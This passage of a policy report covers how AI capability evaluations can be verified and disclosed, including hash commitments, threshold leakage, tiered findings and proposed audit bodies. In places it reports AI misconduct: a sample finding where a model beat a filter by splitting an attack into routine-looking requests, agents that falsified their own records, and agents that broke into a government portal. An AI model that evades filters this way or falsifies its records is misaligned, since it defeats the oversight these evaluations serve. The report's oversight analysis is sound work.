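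The same hardware could solve the simpler problem of showing customers, through a signed hash, whether they are using the model that testers examined. A model's name isn't always enough to tell them, since UK AISI tested two versions of Mythos Preview that had the same public name but quite different abilities. *AViD Workshop 2026* reports that proving which version is running appears possible with current methods. Microsoft already offers a service that lets users verify which model and standing instructions it has approved, according to *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026).

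### Encrypted computation

Cryptography can reduce the need to trust a chip maker. The main methods protect different things.

| Method | What goes in | What happens | What comes out | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Homomorphic encryption | The tester's encrypted questions | The developer's computer runs the model on them without decrypting them | Encrypted answers that only the tester can read | Extremely slow for large models |
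| Secure multi-party computation | The model and questions, split into random-looking pieces | Several computers work on the pieces, and none holds enough to reconstruct them | An agreed result, such as a score | Heavy traffic between computers; fails if too many of them collude |
| Zero-knowledge proof | A hidden model and an agreed test | The developer computes a proof that this model produced this score | A score and a proof that anyone can check | Proofs are costly to produce, and current designs show the developer the test |

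Homomorphic encryption typically makes a computation thousands of times slower, and often far more. A tester might accept this for a few short questions to a small model, but not for 200 long hacking attempts by a frontier model. Bucknall and colleagues point out that existing proposals for zero-knowledge audits protect the developer's model but let the developer see the whole audit. In 2025 they knew of no work that could prove a developer wasn't recording what testers typed.

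Homomorphic encryption keeps the questions private, but the tester needs an added proof to know whether the developer's computer ran the agreed calculation. Neither an enclave nor any of the three methods can show that the developer supplied its best model or that the tester wrote good questions.

### Committing to a test before running it

A cheaper technique lets an agency prove that it didn't change a secret test after seeing the results. A hash function such as SHA-256 turns a file of any length into a string of 64 characters. Changing one comma in the file produces a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to find another file with the same hash.

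In the invented cyber evaluation described earlier, there were 40 tasks and a threshold of 20. The agency could commit to both as follows:

1. Before it receives the model, the agency puts the tasks, answers and scoring rule in one file and the threshold in another.
2. It adds a different long random number to each file.
3. It calculates a hash of each file and publishes the two hashes, with the date, in a register that it can't edit.
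4. It runs the test and reaches a verdict.
5. An inspector with a clearance gets the original files, including the random numbers, and calculates the hashes again.
6. The inspector announces whether they match the published ones.

Without the random numbers, anyone could find the threshold by hashing all 41 possible values, from 0 to 40, and seeing which one matched. Using two files lets the agency reveal an old threshold later while keeping the tasks secret.

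Anthropic openly changed the threshold for its virus-protocol trial. If a developer made a similar change secretly, a hash commitment would reveal it. The commitment can't show that the original threshold was sensible, because a bad test also produces a valid hash.

Matching hashes don't prove that the agency used the committed tasks, so the inspector has to compare the file with the transcripts. The hashes also don't show how hard the testers tried, whether someone had leaked the tasks, or whether the developer later released the same model. An agency could also commit to several thresholds and show the inspector only the most convenient one. The register should therefore allow only one commitment for each evaluation and keep later corrections visible.

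An agency sometimes has a legitimate reason to change a test halfway through. OpenAI's audit of a programming benchmark, for example, found checks that rejected correct answers, and an agency that finds such a fault should fix it. The hashes will then fail to match unless the agency publishes a new hash and dates the correction.

Hashing the transcripts would show whether anyone had altered them later. It wouldn't help with the agents at OpenAI that falsified parts of their own records as they worked, because the false entries were there from the start. Most people would never see the files, so they would still rely on the inspector.

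### What three successes in ten can tell a reader

UK AISI reported that Mythos Preview completed a simulated 32-step attack in three of ten attempts. With only ten attempts, its true success rate could be well above or below 30 percent.

A 95 percent confidence interval gives the range of success rates that fit the result reasonably well. The exact method looks for the lowest rate, p, at which three or more successes in ten would still happen 2.5 percent of the time:

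1 − (1 − p)^10 − 10p(1 − p)^9 − 45p²(1 − p)^8 = 0.025

The answer is about 0.067. For the upper end, it looks for the highest rate at which three or fewer successes would happen 2.5 percent of the time:

(1 − p)^10 + 10p(1 − p)^9 + 45p²(1 − p)^8 + 120p³(1 − p)^7 = 0.025

This gives an upper bound of about 0.652, so the model's true success rate under those conditions could plausibly be anywhere from about 7 to 65 percent. If it had succeeded in 30 of 100 attempts, the range would have been about 21 to 40 percent.

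The newer version of Mythos Preview completed the same attack in six of ten attempts, which gives a range of about 26 to 88 percent for its true success rate and overlaps a lot with the earlier version's range. If both versions had a success rate near 50 percent, a gap of three or more successes would appear about a quarter of the time. The case that the newer version was better therefore also rests on its success on UK AISI's other simulated network, which the earlier version never completed.

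The interval around a success rate reflects random variation between runs, but not how much effort the testers put into eliciting the model's abilities. In the invented evaluation, the success rate rose from 17 to 42 percent after the testers spent a week improving the model's tools. A thousand more runs with the original prompts would have estimated the lower rate more precisely without revealing the higher one. A public summary therefore needs to include the number of runs, the computing budget, the time spent on elicitation, and whether the safeguards were on. An attacker would learn very little from these facts.

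### How a few verdicts reveal a secret threshold

Suppose ten models have public scores of 12, 21, 30, 38, 47, 55, 61, 70, 82 and 90 out of 100, and the government restricts any model that reaches a secret threshold of 58. For simplicity, assume the public and secret tests give the same scores. A reader who knows only that the threshold is a whole number from 1 to 100 can use each published designation to rule out some values.

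| Published designation | Thresholds still possible | Number of values |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | 1 to 100 | 100 |
| The model that scored 38 is not covered | 39 to 100 | 62 |
| The model that scored 82 is covered | 39 to 82 | 44 |
| The model that scored 55 is not covered | 56 to 82 | 27 |
| The model that scored 61 is covered | 56 to 61 | 6 |

After four announcements, only six possible values for the threshold remain, and the reader can work out the status of the six unannounced models. There would have been 61 values left if the government had instead announced its decisions on the models that scored 12, 21, 82 and 90. Verdicts on models close to the threshold reveal the most, and these are often the verdicts customers most want to know.

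Real tests would reveal less, because a public score only roughly predicts a classified one. If the two scores could differ by up to three points, the same four announcements would leave 12 possible thresholds, from 53 to 64. Officials can also change the threshold, which makes old verdicts less useful for inferring it.

But a developer could learn more than the public could. The June order lets developers ask whether a model in development is covered, so a company with many saved versions could submit several and see where the answer changed. Officials could prevent this by limiting the number of requests.

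Withholding verdicts wouldn't stop the leak entirely, because release delays also give clues. Officials could add random errors to the announcements, but a hospital relying on them would then sometimes get the wrong answer. Officials would do better to accept that each verdict reveals something and decide whether that matters. A leaked threshold might make the test easier to game, but no one could learn an attack from it.

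### One finding written for four audiences

*What information should AI evaluators share?*, from the AAIMES Network, an international group of government testing bodies, recommends different levels of detail for the public, trusted institutions and developers. It also recommends that evaluators explain the test's purpose and method, the model's settings, the uncertainty and any conflicts of interest. The example below applies this advice to the invented cyber evaluation and adds a version for vetted researchers. It also includes an invented complication, in which the model used an unreported flaw in a remote-access product in nine runs.

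Cleared officials would receive a classified version:

> The model solved 23 of 40 tasks at least once in five attempts, and the threshold is 20, or 50 percent. On other tasks like these, it might solve from 41 to 73 percent. That range includes the threshold, so a different selection of tasks could have changed the verdict. In nine runs, the model exploited an unreported flaw in [product], which two civilian agencies use. Both agencies should disconnect it until the maker supplies a fix. Two of the tasks copy techniques used by [foreign group].

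The developer would receive a confidential version that helps it repair the safeguards:

> With safeguards off, the model succeeded in 84 of 200 runs and exceeded the government's threshold. With safeguards on, it succeeded in 12 of 200. In most of those 12, it split the attack into requests that looked like routine maintenance, and your filter checked each request separately. The agency encloses the 12 transcripts and has retired the five tasks they reveal. It will test your new filter on different tasks. The agency asks you not to train models on the transcripts.

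Vetted researchers would receive enough to criticise the method:

> Testers ran each of 40 tasks five times under each of three conditions. The model succeeded in 17 percent of runs with plain prompts and no safeguards, 42 percent after testers built a scaffold, and 6 percent with safeguards on. The scaffold, which testers tuned for a week on ten separate problems, let the model run commands, keep notes and recover from errors. You may read selected transcripts on the agency's computers, with the attack code and sensitive tasks removed. You may publish criticism of the method after a security review of no more than 30 days.

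The public would receive a version that a hospital or a small company could use:

> The government tested whether this model could break into a company network without human help. It probably can if the network is small and poorly defended. With its safeguards off, the model solved 23 of 40 tasks, given five attempts at each. On similar tasks, it might solve from 41 to 73 percent. Testers had three weeks and spent one of them improving the model's tools, so a determined attacker might do better. With its safeguards on, the model succeeded in 12 of 200 runs. The model exceeded the government's threshold for restricted release. The developer has strengthened its filters, delayed general release by a month, and given early access to 30 organisations that defend critical systems. Installing security updates promptly can help protect against these attacks. The agency has withheld the tasks, transcripts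 and threshold, but it published hashes of the tasks and threshold before the test. The developer did not pay for the test or edit this summary.

The maker of the remote-access product would get a separate private warning, and the agency could add the flaw to the public version once customers had a fix.

The public version reveals that the threshold is no higher than 23. It omits that the result was close, because readers could then place the threshold just below 23. The omission makes the verdict sound firmer than it is, although the range of 41 to 73 percent gives some warning. Someone who can read all four versions should check that the public one is still a fair summary.

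## Proposed bodies that join government and outside evaluators

Somebody has to write the four versions of a finding, send each to the right readers, and check that the public version is fair. No American body is well placed to do this now. CAISI has stopped publishing, the NSA writes mainly for people with clearances, and groups such as METR see only what developers agree to show them. Several organisations have proposed combining the government's secret knowledge and legal powers with the skills of people outside it.

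Any arrangement that joins government and outside evaluators must specify who pays, who gets access to the model, who tests it, who decides what happens after testing, and who publishes the results. A few arrangements already exist, and the others are proposals. California and Illinois have passed laws, Scale AI has an agreement with CAISI, and the Frontier Model Forum shares information among its members.

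| Design | Who pays | Who gets access | Who tests | Who decides | Who publishes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research centers as assessors | The Defense Department | The centers and cleared officials | The centers | Cleared agencies | NIST publishes criteria for trusted partners; agencies control the findings |
| Clearinghouse | Developers that opt in, through fees | Accredited auditors | The auditor the clearinghouse assigns | The clearinghouse picks the auditor; the developer decides on release | Congress would have to set the rule |
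| Contractors | Each side covers its own costs now; the government would commission later tests | The contractor, by agreement with developers | The contractor | Officials, who interpret the results | The contractor or the government |
| State-recognised auditors | The developer | The auditor | The auditor, mainly by checking compliance | The developer decides on release | Illinois requires a public summary and a redacted report |
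| Civilian body in statute | Congress | Government testers, by right if the law says so | Government testers | Whoever the law names | The body, if the law says so |
| Industry sharing | Member companies | Members, as far as each allows | Each developer | Each developer | Members, as they choose |

### Research centers between developers and the NSA

A federally funded research and development center (FFRDC) is a privately run institution that works for a government sponsor and may hold clearances. The United States has 42 of them. MITRE (2025), which runs six, reports that both government and industry trust the centers with proprietary information. MITRE's *FFRDCs* (2025) explains that they neither make nor sell the technology the government buys, so a company that shares its secrets with one is not giving them to a competitor. MITRE is describing its own business and is a candidate for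 the evaluation work.

The Federation of American Scientists' October proposal would have the Defense Department appoint some of these centers to assess models under the June order. The candidates are a MITRE center, MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, and a computing center at the Institute for Defense Analyses. An appointed center would act as an intermediary between the developer and the NSA, but cleared agencies would still make the final decision.

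The federation's model is FedRAMP, the program that approves cloud computing services for federal use. An outside assessor first examines each service. ExecutiveGov's *FedRAMP Updates Readiness Assessment Report Guide, Templates for 3PAOs* describes a report in which the assessor documents what the service can do and attests that it is ready for the approval process. Government officials then decide whether to authorise it.

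Under FedRAMP, cloud companies hire and pay their own assessors, as the factories in Gujarat did. The FFRDC plan improves on this by having the Defense Department pay the research centers. But FedRAMP's security requirements are public, so a cloud company that disagrees with its assessor can point to the rule, which a developer could not do with a classified threshold. The research center might catch a scoring mistake, but the developer would have to trust it to do so.

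The second half of the proposal needs no clearances. NIST would consult the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, then publish "function-based" criteria for trusted partners, based on what an organisation does. A water utility could use them to check whether it qualified, and officials who turned it away would have to explain why. The government could adopt this part without appointing any assessors.

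One objection is that another layer of testing takes time and money, and the government has only 30 days with each model. The federation replies that the centers already have defense contracts, secure buildings and technical staff. This reply is more convincing about buildings than about staff, because anyone who can get the best out of a frontier model could probably earn much more at Anthropic.

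The more serious weakness is that the centers are independent of developers but not of the government. The NSA, which is part of the Defense Department, sponsors the Institute for Defense Analyses center on the federation's list. A center that embarrassed its sponsor would take a risk much like the one METR takes when it criticises OpenAI. Advocates can point to long contracts, typically of at least five years, which give a center less to fear from any single report, but choosing a center with a different sponsor would help more.

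The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda* proposes one such body, a new federally funded research and development center (FFRDC) under the Commerce Department. The center would study security risks but also promote the adoption of American AI products abroad. Having both jobs might make it hesitate to announce that an American product was dangerous.

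#### How airlines share their mistakes

MITRE already runs a similar arrangement for aviation. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and the airlines started the Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing (ASIAS) program in 2007. More than 40 airlines give it flight-recorder data and their employees' safety reports. MITRE holds the data and removes identifying details. A board of government and industry representatives oversees the studies, and the FAA has agreed not to use the data to punish anyone. An airline can compare its record with the industry average but can't look up a rival's record.

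This arrangement supports secrecy about individual companies. An airline will report that its pilots keep approaching a runway too fast if neither the FAA nor a newspaper will use the report against it, and the FAA can still warn every airline about that runway.

The protections also restrict the use of data within the government. In 2013 the Transportation Department's inspector general found that the FAA's own field inspectors had only limited access to ASIAS information. Collecting data also doesn't ensure that anyone acts on it. The FAA had data showing the danger near Washington's Reagan National Airport before an airliner and an Army helicopter collided there in January 2025, killing 67 people. After the crash, investigators counted more than 15,000 occasions since October 2021 on which planes and helicopters there had come close to each other.

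ASIAS would be a poor model for pre-release testing because it relies on data from many flights and many companies. Airlines make millions of flights a year, and averaging across 40 companies conceals each company's results. Averaging across five AI developers would conceal very little. ASIAS would be a much better model for sharing records of how AI agents behave in daily use. Several developers could pool these records to learn which kinds of task most often lead an agent to break its instructions.

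### A clearinghouse that assigns auditors

The federation's other plan is meant to make private auditors independent of the companies they audit. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), by Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh, proposes a federal body that would accredit auditors, oversee them, and assign them to developers. Developers that opted in would pay fees into a fund for the work. As in the Gujarat trial, companies would not choose their own auditors.

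But the factories in Gujarat had to take part, whereas a developer that disliked its auditor could leave the scheme and stop paying its fee. The clearinghouse would then have to choose between keeping its members happy and doing its job, the conflict it is supposed to remove.

The federation compares its plan with financial auditing, in which an independent board supervises the firms that check public companies' accounts. Congress created that board in 2002, after Enron collapsed, and required public companies to fund it. The comparison therefore supports compulsory fees more strongly than voluntary ones.

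Garcia and Singh's best reply is that developers, researchers and politicians of both parties increasingly want independent testing before release. Developers might also join out of self-interest, since insurers could charge less for audited models and government departments could refuse to buy unaudited ones. If either practice became common, a developer would lose money by leaving the scheme.

The proposal gives a legal reason for using private auditors instead of having the government do the testing. It argues that two Supreme Court decisions have weakened independent federal agencies. *Loper Bright* ended judges' practice of deferring to an agency's reading of an unclear law, and *Slaughter* concerned President Trump's dismissal of a member of the Federal Trade Commission. If presidents have more control over federal testers, it may be safer to spread the testing among private groups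 and have the government supervise them. A president who controlled the clearinghouse could still influence how auditors are assigned, so choosing at random among qualified auditors would be wise.

A clearinghouse could also negotiate access and insist on the same terms for every auditor, including the right to tell readers when a redaction matters.

### Contractors that build tests for the government

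In February 2025, Scale AI, which sells data and testing services to developers and governments, agreed to develop tests with CAISI. Scale AI said at the time that the government would create benchmarks and outside companies would do the technical testing. A developer could test its model once with Scale and choose whether to share the results with the government.

Scale AI gave a different account in *AI Is Moving at the Speed of Innovation* (May 2026), saying that its own laboratory builds the benchmarks and runs the tests, while the government supplies expertise and interprets the results. In the same post, Scale complains that model builders control what gets tested and disclosed, although its 2025 terms had let developers keep their results to themselves.

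The first benchmark from the agreement, DualChem, appeared in October 2026. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that CAISI chose the subject, chemistry, after Scale asked which areas of national security to start with. Experts prepared 600 questions whose answers could help with either legitimate work or harm, and reviewers with doctoral-level knowledge checked them. Scale tested about 30 frontier models. The models were typically about 50 percent accurate, and the best reached about 67 percent.

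More worryingly, models did not refuse more often when a question carried high risk and little benefit, as Scale's researchers had expected them to. Even models that recognised a question as potentially dangerous usually answered it. A developer could use this finding to fix its safeguards. A would-be poisoner would learn little from it that he could not learn by asking a chatbot, and Scale keeps the questions private.

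DualChem shows that a contractor can publish useful results from a government partnership even while the government unit involved has stopped publishing its own. It took 20 months, which does not suggest a fast process, although Scale's head of policy, Max Fenkell, told FedScoop that the company "could easily go build this over and over again" in other subjects.

#### Scale's commercial interest

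Scale, itself a third-party evaluator, calls third-party evaluators the "backbone" of the system it wants. The 2025 deal was a cooperative research agreement, under which a federal laboratory may contribute staff and equipment to its partner but not money. Scale therefore had to hope that later contracts would make the work profitable.

Scale also has a conflict of interest that a research center would not. In June 2025 Meta bought 49 percent of Scale and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang, who now leads Meta's AI development. Google or OpenAI might reasonably object to giving an unreleased model to a company partly owned by a competitor. Customers might also question the results of Scale's tests of Meta's models.

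Scale argues in its defence that officials choose the subjects and interpret the results, so it doesn't judge what a score means for policy. This limits but does not remove the damage a biased contractor could do, because whoever writes the questions and the marking scheme strongly influences the score. Officials would need enough expertise to rerun part of the test themselves. They could also give the same job to two contractors with different owners.

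#### Which tests to hand over

A government doesn't need to use contractors for every evaluation. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* (Thurnherr, Trager et al., 2025), a memo published by Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, proposes a way to divide the work. The memo lists eight criteria, although its abstract mentions nine.

| Criterion | How it affects the choice |
|---|---|
| Knowledge of the risk | Rare expertise, for example in virology, favours whoever employs the experts |
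| Sensitivity of information | Classified data favours the government |
| Urgency | A near-term danger with no good test favours whoever can work fastest |
| Incentives | A severe danger favours a publicly accountable body |
| Model access | A test that needs the model's inner workings favours the developer, or someone who can compel it to open up |
| Cost | Expensive data and computing favour an organisation that can afford them |
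| Skill with the method | Difficult elicitation favours experienced model testers |
| Ease of checking | Outsiders can build a test more safely if officials can verify that it works |

The government first asks who could develop a given test, and then which of those candidates would be quick and independent enough. Thurnherr and colleagues apply these questions to three cases. They would keep a test of whether a model gives detailed instructions for advanced biological weapons inside government, because it may need classified data and extensive access to the model. For a test of whether a model helps people misuse public biological knowledge, they would pay several outside groups and perhaps require developers to build tests too. They recommend the same for cyber misuse by someone with ordinary access to a model, because most of the necessary information is unclassified and there is plenty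 of expertise outside government.

That last answer seems to conflict with the June order, which put the NSA in charge of cyber testing. But the memo dates from January 2025, more than a year before any model finished UK AISI's 32-step attack, and its authors expected the right division of work to change. The NSA may also be testing models with their safeguards off, a different case from the one in the memo. Two of the memo's 15 authors worked for Apollo Research and SecureBio, which could expect to receive some of the grants it recommends. Still, the criteria are useful because they apply to one test at a time, and a government that used them would have to explain why a particular cyber test needed secret information.

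### Auditors under state law

California and Illinois have passed laws on outside auditing. The auditors mostly check whether a company has followed rules, and only sometimes how well its model can hack, so they would not do the work of the NSA.

#### California

Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on 9 September 2026. One of them, AB 1405, requires anyone who audits an AI company's compliance with California law to register with the state from 2029. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* lists the main conditions. Auditors may not review their own earlier work or take on an audit if a financial interest would probably affect their judgement. They may not staff an audit with anyone who was responsible for its subject at the company in the past 12 months. They must keep their reports for at least ten years.

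An audit report under AB 1405 must state whether the company followed its own safety standards. None of OpenAI's four outside assessors had the job of checking this in November, so a California audit could fill that gap.

SB 813 adds a higher, voluntary tier for auditors that the state recognises as "independent verification organizations". The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), lets such an organisation accept market-rate payment from the company it assesses, as long as the payment does not depend on the result. Each year the organisation must send the state and the legislature a summary of its methods and any relevant changes in its funding. It may redact trade secrets and security information, but it must keep the full version for five years and, as far as it safely can, describe what kind of material it removed and why. The law does not require it to publish findings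 about any particular model.

Developers do not have to hire any of these organisations. The main inducement is in the law's last section, which makes a completed audit "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm from an AI system. An earlier version offered developers much more. According to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), if a recognised body had certified a model, a court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the injured person proved otherwise. Dropping that presumption was sensible while auditors have such a short record, but it gives developers less reason to volunteer.

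On 18 September, Newsom ordered officials to bring some of the deadlines forward to 2027. He also asked for recommendations by 16 November on placing verifiers inside frontier AI companies and on a "kill switch" that the government could verify.

#### Illinois

Illinois went further and made audits compulsory. SB 315 requires large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year, starting in 2028 or 90 days after they first qualify, whichever is later. The auditor will check compliance with the act and assess the developer's internal controls, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The law firm Wilson Sonsini says the developer must supply everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of documents it published with redactions. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, written before the bill became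 law, notes that the auditor's pay may not depend on the findings.

Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* reports that a high-level summary of the audit results and a redacted report must go to the public, the state attorney general and the state's emergency management agency within 30 days. Illinois has therefore chosen a form of tiered disclosure, which gives the auditor full access and gives the public and state officials an edited version.

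#### Who hires the auditor

Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, defended California's approach by saying that "we cannot expect industry to simply grade its own homework", as CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* reported. But in both states the company still chooses and pays its auditor. A ban on payment by results doesn't solve this, because an auditor who wants to be hired again next year has a reason to be lenient even if this year's fee is fixed. The auditors in Gujarat had the same incentive under the old system.

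Supporters can reply that registration gives the state a way to punish bad auditors, and that Illinois will have public reports for critics to compare. Both are improvements on a private contract. But a compliance audit can still miss the most important problems, because a developer can pass by promising very little in its safety framework. State auditors also have no right to see the NSA's benchmark. And the laws may not survive, because in December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

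### A civilian testing body set up by Congress

CAISI exists by decision of commerce secretaries. No statute established it or required it to publish, so officials could rename it, remove its directors and halt its reports. In 2024, committees in both chambers of Congress approved bills to establish the institute in law, but neither bill passed.

In September 2025, Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Richard Blumenthal introduced a Senate bill that would create a testing program in the Energy Department. The bill, one of those pending in late 2026, would end voluntary testing. Developers would have to take part before they could deploy an advanced model, and those that refused would face fines of at least $1 million a day. Secret testing would continue, because the bill calls for classified testing and, where feasible, classified assessments by independent third parties.

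The Congressional Research Service points to two others. The Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act would require evaluation of some systems before deployment, but it addresses discrimination in decisions such as hiring and housing. The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, still a discussion draft in July, would outline security testing and transparency rules for frontier models. Bills not enacted before this Congress ends in January 2027 will expire, so supporters will probably have to start again.

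Funding matters as much as legal status. *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), summarises a plan for a much larger CAISI with its own high-security computers. It estimates that the center would cost $155 million to $275 million to set up and $67 million to $155 million a year to run. The low end of the yearly range is almost seven times CAISI's present budget. The enlarged center would also give emergency assessments directly to the president.

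A permanent testing body would still be vulnerable to politics. The president could dismiss its director, and Congress could cut its budget. Gathering model secrets in one place would also create a target, a danger the Congressional Research Service raises about the June order. Advocates can answer that a law would at least make interference harder to hide. If the statute required a verdict within 30 days, an official could not cancel that duty by privately telling the agency to stop publishing. Anyone could see that a verdict was late, and a judge might order the agency to produce it.

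#### What crash tests can teach

Car safety testing shows how a duty to publish has worked over several decades. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) contrasts AI testing with the work of the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which crashes cars with dummies inside, analyses the results and shares them with the public. In 1972, Congress told the Transportation Department to develop crash information for car buyers. The government began its public tests with 1979 models, running them into a barrier at 35 miles an hour, five miles an hour faster than the legal standard then required. It gets ordinary cars from dealers, so manufacturers can't send specially strengthened ones.

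Buyers could compare models, and manufacturers improved their cars. Eventually so many cars earned four or five stars that the ratings were of little use to buyers, and the government introduced harder tests for 2011 models.

Public tests also encourage manufacturers to prepare for them. In 2012 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a group funded by insurers, began to test what happens when the front corner on the driver's side hits an obstacle. Several manufacturers strengthened that side. When the institute tried the same crash on the passenger side of seven small SUVs in 2016, only one performed well enough for a good rating, although all seven had earned one on the driver's side. AI developers could likewise prepare for a published cyber test. The institute discovered the problem by running a version of the test that manufacturers had not prepared for, and AI evaluators can use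 hidden tasks for the same purpose.

Crash-test programs offer a precedent for publishing an evaluation's verdict, score and general method. The precedent doesn't extend to transcripts, which could help attackers in a way that a crash-test report can't. Crash testers also buy the product they test, which evaluators can't do before an AI model is on sale. A similar public program for AI would be easiest to run after release, much as GAO's investigators tested four chatbots through ordinary accounts.

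### Sharing within the industry

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the next year. In March 2025 the Forum announced that its members had agreed to share information about flaws in their models and safeguards, threats from people trying to misuse the models, and new capabilities that could be dangerous. If one company finds a prompt that defeats its filters, the others can check their own filters before an attacker tries it.

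This is quick and needs no action from Congress. Companies may also be more open with engineers who face the same problems than with an agency that can restrict their products. The weakness is that members decide what everyone else learns. A member can keep quiet about an embarrassing result, and the Forum has no power to inspect that member's models. Members also compete, so they may be slow to share a capability that would reveal how they trained a model.

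*Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien, Ee and colleagues, 2024) proposes a central clearinghouse that would pass early warnings about dangerous AI capabilities among developers, federal agencies and other private organisations. Agencies could then tell a power company, for example, to prepare while the developer was still working on safeguards. The clearinghouse would handle information about the capabilities of the models themselves, unlike the White House's GOLD EAGLE clearinghouse, which handles software vulnerabilities.

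#### The secret ratings of nuclear plants

The best argument for industry self-policing comes from nuclear power. American utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, months after the Three Mile Island accident, and fund it through dues. About every two years, a team that includes staff from other companies' plants spends several days at each plant, watches people work, and rates the plant from 1 (best) to 5.

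INPO does not publish the ratings, but it tells the utilities' chief executives how their plants compare, and no executive wants to rank last in front of the others. The industry's mutual insurer has also used the ratings to set premiums. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses the plants, can read INPO's evaluations but does not release them. A public-interest group sued for INPO reports that the commission held, and in 1992 the D.C. Circuit ruled for the commission because INPO had supplied the reports voluntarily and did not customarily make such information public. An AI version of INPO could probably keep its reports private on similar grounds.

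Secrecy has let INPO's visitors be blunt, but private criticism was not always enough. INPO criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years without much improvement. In March 1987 the commission shut the plant down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO's president then wrote the utility a scathing letter, and the utility's senior executives left. INPO had known about the poor management well before the shutdown, but the utility changed only after a regulator with legal power acted.

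The Frontier Model Forum lacks most of what makes INPO effective. Every American nuclear utility belongs to INPO, which sends outsiders into plants, and a regulator that can close a plant sees the results. The Forum's members could not supply a regulator themselves, but they could copy the visits without waiting for a law. For example, a team from Google and Anthropic could spend a week examining how OpenAI contains its agents, as long as the team did not see training methods.

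The three precedents therefore support different approaches to secrecy. The aviation example supports sharing lessons while hiding which company supplied the data, and the nuclear one supports keeping ratings private if a regulator can see them. The car safety one supports publishing ratings with the product's name. Much of the difference arises because ASIAS and INPO rely on companies to volunteer their own mistakes, while crash testers can test a car without the company's cooperation.

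### One model under three designs

In a hypothetical case, a developer plans to give a new model to trusted partners on day 30. In tests by the developer's staff, the model solved 18 of 40 hacking tasks. The threshold for restricted treatment is 20. With a better scaffold the model would solve 21, but the developer doesn't know that yet.

Under the research-center design, the developer submits the model on day 1. The center builds its own scaffold and finds by day 16 that the model solves 21 tasks. It sends a classified report to the NSA. On day 22, cleared officials decide that the model is covered and tell the developer, but they do not say how close the result was. A regional hospital group meets NIST's published criteria and is on the partner list, so it gets the model on day 30 and starts looking for flaws in its own network.

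Suppose instead that Congress has created a civilian body with a right of access and a duty to publish a verdict within 30 days. Its testers also find 21 solved tasks by day 16. On day 20 they give the developer a draft and the relevant transcripts, and the developer spends the remaining time strengthening its filters. On day 30 the body publishes a page in which it names the model, reports that the model passed the threshold, and describes the test in general terms.

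Under industry sharing, the developer believes its own figure of 18. On day 8, another member of the Forum circulates a new scaffolding technique. The developer tries it, gets 21 on day 15, and warns the other members on day 20, but no rule requires it to tell the government.

| Who learns what by day 30 | Research center | Civilian body | Industry sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer | That the model is covered | Its score, with transcripts | Its score, after a rival's tip |
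| NSA and other cleared officials | Everything the center found | Everything the body found, if the law provides for sharing | Whatever the developer tells them |
| Rival developers | Nothing official | The public verdict | The scaffolding technique and the warning |
| A hospital on the partner list | That it has a powerful model to use | The public verdict, with the model | Nothing, unless the developer adds a note |
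| A hospital not on the list | Nothing | The public verdict | Nothing |
| Congress | The report, if cleared members or staff ask and officials agree | The public verdict, and more in private | Nothing |

Both designs with an outside tester expose the developer's mistake. Industry sharing exposes it only because a competitor happened to circulate the right technique in time. But it is the only one of the three designs that gives the technique to rival developers, whose models may have the same hidden ability.

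The hospital that was not on the partner list learns of the danger by day 30 only from the civilian body's public page. Attackers can read the page too, but they learn that a model they cannot yet use is good at hacking, while the hospital gets some time to install its security updates. The developer would have reason to oppose the page, because its model passed the threshold by only one task out of 40, and a customer who reads that it "passed the threshold" will not know how small the margin was.

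## Sharing findings between governments

The hospitals in that example are American. A hospital in Canada or Kenya may run the same software and face the same attackers, but it would see only the civilian body's public page. Developers sell frontier models internationally, and the damage also crosses borders. CNA reported that an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government health portal in June 2026 and that Australian officials disclosed the breach three months later. India's cybersecurity agency, CERT-In, has said that AI agents gained access to sensitive data at Indian companies. The agents belonged to Anthropic and OpenAI, according to The Indian Express' *Centre's key cybersecurity agency secures access to Anthropic's Mythos AI model*.

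A country that wants to run its own tests needs money, experts and a developer's cooperation. Few governments can spend as much on this work as Britain does. Its latest budget set aside £500 million for a package that includes testing frontier models and protecting schools and hospitals, according to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026).

Even a country with access to a model may learn little about it. CERT-In recently got access to Mythos but is running only small experiments, because it doesn't want to expose government data to a model on somebody else's servers.

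### Methods, results and models

A government can share its testing methods, its results, or access to a model. Each carries different risks and needs approval from different people.

| What governments share | Who can permit it | Main risks | Ways to reduce them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Methods, such as testing software and advice on elicitation | The tester | Developers train for the test; attackers copy a technique | Share the design and keep the live tasks private |
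| Results | The tester, within its contracts and secrecy rules | An unrepaired flaw becomes known; a rival learns what an ally's agencies can do | Send sensitive parts through secure channels |
| Access to a model | The developer and, in practice, its home government | Theft, accidents during tests, loss of the user's own data | Test on the developer's servers or in a secure enclave |

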